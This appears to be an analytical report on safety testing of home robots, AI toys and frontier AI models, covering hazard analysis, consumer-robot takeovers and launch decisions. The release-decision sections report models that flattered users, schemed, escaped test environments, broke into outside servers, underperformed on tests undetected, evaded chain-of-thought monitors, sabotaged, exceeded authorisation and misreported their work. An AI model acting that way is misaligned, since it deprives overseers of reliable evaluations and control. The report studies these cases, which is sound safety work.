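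Google's guidance is more cautious than its announcements. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a robot's ability to stop when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot. The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Read strictly, this could rule out a robot that carries hot drinks around a house. A manufacturer that builds such a robot on ER 2 would have to provide its own evidence that the robot is safe, and could not rely on Google's benchmarks.

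### Red teaming and hazard analysis

Engineers were looking for dangers in machines long before anyone red-teamed an AI model. One common method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list each part of a machine, every way it could fail and what would follow. They then decide what to fix first based on how likely and how severe each failure is. For a home robot, one entry might be that the gripper drops a mug and spills hot coffee on someone's arm, which is unlikely but serious.

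This works well for motors and brakes, which wear out or break, but is harder to apply to a neural network that mistakes a knife for a pear. Nothing has broken, and the network may repeat the error every time it processes that scene. Khlaaf, whose work Azeem and colleagues follow here, therefore criticises methods that assume random hardware failures and prefers to assess the whole system within stated operating conditions. For example, a company might show that its robot is safe on one floor of a home with no small children, even if it could not show that it is safe everywhere.

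Red teaming and hazard analysis complement each other. A hazard analysis gives the red team a list of harms to look for and a way to rank its findings. The red team may discover a dangerous combination that the analysis missed, such as a harmless command, a misplaced book and a lit stove. RedVLA is closer to hazard analysis than its name suggests, because it starts from a fixed list of dangerous objects and forbidden events. Its designers acknowledge that this limits the risks it can uncover.

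Researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Michigan tried to combine the two approaches in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025). They began with a simple list of situations a robot might meet and actions it could take. A scripted chatbot, acting as the red team, went through the list asking what else could happen and whether each action's assumptions would hold. ChatGPT, on the blue team, proposed additions, and one of the researchers chose which to pursue. This is more like a key assumptions check than an attack. The researcher who chose the additions had also designed the method.

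A planning program used the lists to look for safe plans after five rounds in each of eight imagined settings, which ranged from a lunar base to a house with curious children and pets. It found safe plans for 350 of 400 problems, including 44 of the 50 set in the house with children. Performance improved from round to round, so the questions did help. The study does not show whether they helped more than an experienced safety engineer could have in the same time.

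The team also tried the approach on two physical robots, which responded safely in 10 of 12 trials. One robot succeeded in all seven of its trials in a mock lunar base, and a humanoid succeeded in three of five in a mock household. Both failures occurred because the humanoid did not detect the hazard. It recognised some hazards by colour, and the lighting changed how the colours looked. The robots responded safely whenever they detected the hazard, so a better list of hazards would not have prevented either failure.

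The lighting problem also affects how much protection extra safeguards give. Google DeepMind, like Azeem and colleagues, uses the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each safeguard has holes but several layered together stop most accidents. Suppose a planner misses one hazard in ten, and so does a separate guard. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only one time in 100. If they share a camera and every miss comes from dim light, both will miss it one time in ten, so the guard adds no protection. A red team can look for such shared weaknesses by dimming the lights and watching every safeguard at once.

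### How well simulators predict real robots

| Study | Tests without a physical robot | Physical trials | Same conditions in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | Simulated robots | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (RedVLA) | 8,100 simulated trials, besides those used to place the objects | 10 per task, on three tasks | No |
| Majumdar and colleagues (RoboART) | 100 edited pictures per condition | More than 500 | Yes |
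| Sheetz and colleagues | 400 planning problems | 12 | No |

Researchers use simulators partly to save time. If each of RedVLA's 8,100 trials had taken five minutes on a single physical robot, they would have required 28 days of continuous running. A simulator also records every contact, which let the researchers trace seven accidents to the back of one finger.

Zhang and colleagues also tested π0 and π0.5 on a real Franka arm, a common research robot. The arm put a cup, a carrot or a pear in a bowl more than 90% of the time. When they laid a knife on the object or stood cups in the way, the arm grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, so the behaviour is not just an artefact of the simulator. But the rate is very uncertain because each task had only ten trials. Unsafe behaviour in eight of ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to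 97%. The tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so the results do not show whether a scene that is twice as dangerous in the simulator is twice as dangerous on a real table.

RoboART had a more thorough check, because its designers compared a prediction with physical trials for each condition. However, it works from edited photographs, which leave out anything a camera cannot see. A mug full of water can look the same from the side as an empty one but weigh twice as much. Visible changes can also be wrong, since the editing model changed the colour of the light but not the shadows. A physics simulator can account for the water's weight, but Majumdar and colleagues note that building an accurate simulator for a new place can take months, and that its camera images usually still differ a good deal from real ones.

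These gaps matter more when a simulated robot passes a test than when it fails. A team can check a failure by repeating it on a real arm with a rubber knife, which takes only an afternoon if the failure turns out to be an artefact of the simulation. After a pass, the team has no particular scene to repeat, and the real danger may be something the simulator left out, such as a wet floor or a toddler.

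## Flaws found in robots and AI toys after they went on sale

Laboratory researchers have mostly not studied remote takeover, but hobbyists and independent security researchers have repeatedly taken over robots that people already own. They usually start with one or two shop-bought machines and no inside information. A team working for the manufacturer would also have the design documents, so the outsiders' findings give a rough idea of what the company could have found before launch.

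### Robot vacuums

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the servers of the Chinese drone maker DJI had given one customer, Sammy Azdoufal, an owner's access to nearly 7,000 Romo robot vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal, who discovered this by accident, could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on the microphones and draw up floor plans.

A DJI spokesperson told the technology news site The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still responding to him, including the journalist's own, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. DJI then admitted that its servers had not checked permissions properly, and said it had issued patches on 8 and 10 February. It also said it had found the problem itself in late January, according to the news aggregator Particle.news'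 *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*, which would mean the fix took about two weeks. Azdoufal said that other weaknesses remained, including a way to bypass the camera's PIN. Tom's Hardware reported that he later collected a $30,000 reward.

A researcher known as tokay0 found a similar fault in Shark vacuums. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the cloud service, but the certificates came with far too many permissions, so one taken from a single vacuum could be enough to command others. tokay0 bought two vacuums and used one to take control of the other. On some models, an intruder could also get the live camera feed, a map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

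*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of the cloud service in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a probe of the command feature. An attacker might have been able to reach those vacuums, but there is no public evidence that any criminal did.

The manufacturer, SharkNinja, acknowledged the report in March 2026. It had still not fixed the flaw on 13 July, when tokay0 published it after the customary 90 days had run out, according to CyberInsider. SharkNinja fixed it on its own servers on 20 July, so customers had nothing to install. The repair came within a week of publication after four months of waiting, which suggests that the engineering was not the main obstacle, although the company may have started work before July.

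Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester whom Rogerson quotes, called the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The service checked the caller's identity but not whether the caller had the right to control that particular vacuum. A company can test for this by trying to command one of its own robots with another's credentials. SharkNinja had reason to check for such a flaw. The DJI case was in the news a month before SharkNinja acknowledged the report about its own vacuums, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had issued a notice about another maker's products, *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), more than a year earlier.

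### The Unitree G1

The G1 is a humanoid robot that weighs about 40 kilograms and costs about $20,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the robot and showed in August 2026 that he could take full control of it from Bluetooth range without a password. Laflamme wrote that an intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and disable its collision detection. A hacked G1 could also spread the attack to another in range, though Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room.

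He had combined several weaknesses. One was another missing ownership check. The cloud service of Unitree, the Chinese manufacturer, would unlock a robot's secret key for any customer who asked, whether or not they owned the robot. Most of the others were failures to check incoming data, a mistake programmers have known about for decades. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates the severity of one flaw at 8.7 out of 10 in its public record, *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), and assigns it to a standard class of software weakness.

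Laflamme told Unitree about the cloud flaw in May. The company added the ownership check about two months later, before he published, and paid him $5,000. The flaws in the robot's own software took longer to address. At publication, nobody could confirm which version fixed them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). It is unclear how many G1s were exposed. Activant Capital, an investment firm, puts Unitree's shipments at more than 37,000 robots, but that includes its robot dogs.

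In September 2025, two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a way to take over four Unitree robot models, including the G1, through the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up Wi-Fi, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. They had been trying to report it since the spring, according to BeyondMachines. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reported second-hand that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch.

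Laflamme himself had given another warning in February 2026. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how he and a colleague bought a Unitree Go2 robot dog, worked on it for seven days and found two ways to take it over. Anyone red-teaming the G1 that spring would have known to start with the wireless set-up.

### Energize Lab's companion robots

In October 2026 The Verge reported another discovery by Azdoufal. He could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 Eilikos, small talking companions made by Energize Lab. These appeared to be all the Eilikos in active use. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children, and the company had stored some children's photographs at web addresses that anyone could open, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

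A reporter bought an Eiliko robot and talked to it for ten minutes. When asked whether it shared what it heard, the robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then altered the robot's memory remotely, and it claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. In a later test it issued sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could do this to the whole fleet at once. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the flaws.

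Some of the robot's safeguards kept working throughout. It still warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. A red team that tested only the language model's answers might have passed the robot, even though a stranger could read its conversations and rewrite its memory.

### AI toys

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys with built-in chatbots and found flaws by talking to them, without any hacking. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore. The National (2025) reported that it explained how to light a match and discussed sex in detail, in some conversations for more than ten minutes. It also brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned.

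OpenAI cut FoloToy off from its models for breaking its rules. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys and told PIRG that it was auditing all its products, according to Futurism's *Bear Market*. About a week later Kumma was back on sale, after what the company called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*). In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children about matches or kinks, according to a reposted news article, Aggregoctt's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

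If FoloToy could correct the worst answers in a week or two, it could have done so before the first sale. But a bear that now answers PIRG's questions acceptably may still give bad answers to others.

A year later PIRG tested seven toys, and two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to look for knives. The other, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, had already talked about bondage in tests by PIRG and NBC News in December 2025, according to *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content*, a page on the aggregator Particle.news, so its maker had most of a year to deal with the problem. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

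Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then moved to stop selling two of the tested toys, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that by 3 December Amazon was removing many more AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones. Unlike most red teams, Amazon and OpenAI could stop a sale without the manufacturer's agreement.

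PIRG's results don't show how often a typical child would hear something unsuitable, because its testers deliberately tried to draw out unsuitable answers. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews products for families, judged 27% of AI toys' answers in its own tests inappropriate for children. That figure also depends on what the testers asked.

### Could a competent team have found them?

| Product | Who found the flaw | Number exposed | Time to a fix | What might have caught it before sale |
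|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | One owner, by accident | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | About two weeks, by DJI's account | Routine check of ownership |
| Shark vacuums | One researcher with two vacuums | Perhaps 674,000 in one region | About four months | Routine check of ownership |
| Unitree G1 | One researcher in three months | Not known | About two months for the cloud, up to four for the robot | Routine check for part of it, an imaginative attacker for the whole |
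| Eiliko | One researcher, with a news site | About 68,000 robots | Company would not answer questions | Routine check of who can open stored data |
| Kumma | Consumer group | Not known | One to two weeks for the worst answers | A list of obvious questions and some long conversations |

Finding most of these faults took no special insight. A basic checklist should include trying to control somebody else's robot, opening a stored photograph without logging in, and asking a toy about knives.

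The full attack on the G1 combined several weaknesses. Someone who tested the app, the cloud service and the robot separately might have rated some of them as minor, and it took an attacker who wanted control of the whole robot to see how they fitted together. But Unitree's ownership check was enough to block the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, so a routine test could have stopped this particular route even if nobody had imagined the full attack. Similarly, engineers could keep strangers out of the Eiliko toy's memory without foreseeing that someone might make it tell a child that her parents are dead, which most engineers would not think of.

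Other faults may appear only once a product is in use. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) discusses a June 2026 video of a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest. A test with a child-sized dummy might have revealed the danger, but only if the testers had expected a child to stand so close. PIRG found in 2025 that two of the four toys it tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, and no test before release could show how a year of this would affect a four-year-old.

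A fault can also become easier to anticipate once someone has reported it. Before PIRG published its results in November 2025, a toy company might have been excused for not testing whether its filters weakened during a long conversation. After that, any competent tester should have included such a test.

Some of these flaws were found quickly, which may make them look easier to find than they were. Other people may have spent a week on a Go2, found nothing and had little reason to write about it. Such unreported failures matter less for a missing ownership check, because anyone who tries to command a second robot will get the same result. AI tools are reducing the work needed to find flaws. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to study his vacuum's network traffic. In a test that Anthropic reported in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in existing software without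 any hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A manufacturer can run such a tool on its own code before launch, when outsiders usually don't have the code.

### What the databases count

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis covered 1,134 records. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 897 of these (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

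The database had 255 records of flaws specific to robots. An attacker on the network could exploit 167 of them (65%) without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. The group judged that 81 (32%) could seriously affect physical safety.

These figures support the view that remote attackers could use most known robot flaws, but the recorded flaws are not a random sample of all flaws. Researchers may prefer to look at wireless connections and cloud accounts. The community's organisers include researchers from VicOne, according to CTFtime, and VicOne sells security for such machines. A record without confirmed evidence of a fix may also describe a flaw that the manufacturer has quietly repaired. Other flaws seem to remain unfixed. For example, anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog that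 armed forces use, could steer it without a login, and INCIBE's notice listed no solution.

Incident databases start from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that covers the 2025 flaw in Unitree's robots. The entry, OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025), has a summary written by AI. Such a database can include a toy's remarks about knives, which a list of security weaknesses would probably leave out, but it will miss anything journalists didn't report.

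Neither kind of database can show what share of robots is unsafe, because neither counts the products that passed testing. If a company's red team had noticed a missing ownership check and had it fixed before launch, there would be no news story and probably no record. A sample of known failures therefore can't show how often review before release works.

The scandals also reveal little about why review failed, since manufacturers seldom say whether they tested. DJI may never have checked whether one customer could control another's vacuum, its testers may have checked and missed the fault, or they may have reported it and been overruled. Better testers would help only in the first two cases.

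Companies' responses to the flaws suggest that finding them earlier would not always have been enough. SharkNinja took about four months to fix a fault that an outsider had already demonstrated, with hundreds of thousands of vacuums in people's homes. An employee who reported the same fault before launch could not have pointed to angry customers or published the finding after 90 days. But a fix before launch is usually cheaper, and at that stage the company has not yet told anyone that the product is safe.

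## Release decisions before and after adversarial review

Makers of toys and robot vacuums seldom explain how they decided a product was ready to sell. The big AI developers explain more, partly because their major releases usually come with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For a handful of launches since 2025, outsiders can compare what reviewers thought beforehand with what the company then did.

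### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, results looked good both in automated tests on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, in which the company studied how a small number of users reacted to the new version. But some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

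OpenAI released the model because its test results were good, despite a sense that something was wrong with it. The company later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor way to detect excessive agreement with users, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

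The testers were not a red team, because OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. In the experiments on dissent, sincere objectors did better than appointed ones. The testers were sincere, but they had only an impression to offer. A red teamer might have turned that impression into a finding in an afternoon, for instance by describing an obviously terrible plan to the model and showing colleagues that the model praised it.

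It doesn't follow that a company should cancel a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and its account does not cover how often testers had doubts about the updates that turned out fine.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence came from a rough proxy measure or testers' impressions. Until then, it had tested for deception mostly to track progress.

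### Three Claude models

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo advised against deploying it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* gives Apollo's reason, that the model "schemes and deceives at such high rates". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and disclosed the advice in the model's system card.

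Customers got a later version than the one Apollo had tested, so Anthropic did not simply overrule its evaluator. The weak point was the retest, because Anthropic was checking its own repair. A comment in the forum post calls it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) did include a detailed assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as people intend. Anthropic had brought in Apollo to reduce blind spots in its own assessment, but *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, expressed doubt that a second assessment had found many of them.

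Anthropic also released the model under stricter safeguards, the ASL-3 Standard, but these were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model and its use in developing weapons, so they did little about scheming. The later record of Claude Opus 4 can't show whether Apollo was right, because the warning concerned a version that never went on sale.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. According to the news site NCT, there were more than 40 of these partners, and the 244-page system card disclosed that early versions had escaped from secured test environments and deliberately scored low on evaluations. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws,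 about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. The restriction therefore had a reasonable basis, though outsiders still disagree about how dangerous a general release would have been.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had had about two months to repair their software before the public got anything comparable. FAR.AI's tests provide some outside evidence on the safeguards, which withstood the attacks. Few launch decisions get an outside check of that kind, but it does not show how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

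### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

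The company was already dealing with a separate incident. In July it had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were working on a hacking test and were looking for information that would help them complete it. No customer was involved. The test of a dangerous ability had caused the harm, so a review just before release would have come too late.

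OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for a slowdown that included a two-week pause in some training. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links the pause more closely to the break-in. The evaluations of Astra led to the tighter controls on Astra itself. Pre-release testing was therefore only part of the reason for the slowdown.

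By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because some of these flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new set of 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on them than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Under the direction of experts, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

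Those tests established how dangerous the model could be, while red teaming tested whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's testers repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the old fixes still held, then used automated attackers to look for new jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate screening software could still block the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

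OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and deliberately left the surrounding security systems vulnerable to see whether the models would attack them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement in avoiding the kind of accident OpenAI had just had, but future accidents may be of a different kind.

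OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a result that had worsened. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI noted that it had instructed the model to hide in most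 of these cases, and that Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But a developer that relies on test results has good reason to worry about a model that can deliberately underperform without being detected.

OpenAI's reviewers changed both Astra's release date and what the public could do with the model. It is less clear whether they could have stopped the release altogether. The Preparedness Framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

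### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, before launch. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It would also push ahead without asking for permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised these problems during internal testing and that the company had been aiming for an October release.

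In Ha's *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model that gives up at the first obstacle is useless, but one that never gives up may go around a restriction. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than GPT-6, but worse at staying within its authorisation and reporting back. An ordinary test of task completion would have shown only an improvement. Similarly, the laboratory robots that completed more tasks also knocked over more wine bottles.

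This is the clearest case here of internal testing stopping a launch. It also seems consistent with the policy OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode. In early 2025 the company did not usually block launches over deception test results, but 17 months later it cancelled one largely because of them.

But other pressures also favoured cancellation. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation. The cancelled model was probably also easier to give up than GPT-6 would have been. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI told reporters that new models meeting its standard would arrive soon. A robot manufacturer with only one product and a warehouse full of stock would find it much harder to cancel.

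By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. That is consistent with the company having used the delay to fix the problem. But Gray Swan's tracker has no score for GPT-6.1, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Government orders

Two other launches changed because of the US government. In June 2026, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied and released the model to around 20 organisations, but said it did not want government control of access to become normal, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI planned the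 wider release for 9 July.

On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw it and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had already reviewed the model, added safeguards and decided to sell it, so the suspension can't be attributed to the company's own red team.

| Launch | Main reason for the decision | Decision | What happened next |
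|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good user ratings, despite testers' unease | Release | OpenAI began withdrawing it after four days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's own assessment, after an outside warning about an early version | Release of a later version | The early version never went on sale |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | Selected organisations only | A similar model went on general sale in June |
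| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Same concern about hacking | Release with added safeguards | The government forced a suspension of nearly three weeks |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | About 20 organisations only | Wider release in July |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of hacking ability, and the Hugging Face incident | Delay, then release with limits | On sale, with a cancelled successor |
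| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of honesty and staying within bounds | Cancellation | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 by late November |

Companies sometimes delay a release without giving a specific reason. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which it released the following month. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the company wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, but mentions no finding, so the testers may have found a serious problem or none at all.

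### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robotics has no comparable series of published decisions. The best-known dispute is a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in federal court in November 2025.

According to CNBC, Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had already cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then funded the company, and fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct complaints. Figure responded that it had fired Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations were false and that it would discredit them in court.

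If Gruendel is right, Figure had found a serious danger, and the people who could have acted on the warning didn't. We can learn little from the suit about how Figure handles safety if the company's account is correct instead. A complaint presents one side's case, and a statement emailed to a reporter is even weaker evidence. A trial could produce test records, which would be more useful than either.

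There is little other evidence. Google DeepMind publishes a model card for its robot planner, but a model card does not cover the decision to sell a particular robot. No robot manufacturer seems to have published an account of delaying or cancelling a launch because of what its red team found, though some have probably done this without disclosing it.

### Who can stop a launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisers therefore answer to people who also have to worry about revenue and competitors, whereas the US Navy's submarine analysts answered to someone outside their programme.

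In October 2026 a dispute over the dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of how freely OpenAI's staff can challenge the company. The dismissals became public on 1 October. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The letter's recipients included the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, both of which are supposed to check OpenAI's release decisions.

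Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the three researchers had broken its trust, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

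Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared. The accounts may be partly compatible, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do useful safety work. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company. But outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what the logs mean, and even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who think they could be fired for explaining will probably explain less.

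The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This was their impression, not a survey finding, and they had reason to be angry. There is also some evidence against it, because OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 only days before the dismissals became public, over problems its own researchers had raised. Researchers could apparently still report bad test results to the company, though discussing them with outsiders may be riskier.

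OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff by August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and co-written the company's paper on outside red teaming. People leave jobs for many reasons, but a new reviewer is usually less able to delay a launch than one who has been there for years.

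The company has since added formal checks. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to set out structured safety evidence before continuing the largest training runs. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it introduced a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. This addresses one gap, because a review only at launch would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during research.

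The rule is less than three weeks old, so nobody can yet know how often reviewers will oppose a release. Much will depend on whether the leadership can overrule them, as it can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and whether anyone outside the company learns when it does.

Even reviewers with the power to stop a release face the argument that it is pointless for one developer to stop alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The argument has some force against a long pause, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse any delay, since OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer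 and still released its most capable model in September.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw that pause as a good sign and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also credits OpenAI for the cancellation, but objects that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection is strongest when the company decides correctly, because a good decision makes it easy to forget that the next one could be wrong.

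### From changed launches to avoided harm

It is well documented that reviewers changed some of these launches, but how much harm they prevented can only be inferred. Nobody outside OpenAI used GPT-6.1, so there is no record of what it would have done after release. It might have deleted somebody's files in its first week, or the monitoring software might have stopped it, or OpenAI might have withdrawn it in four days, as it did with the GPT-4o update.

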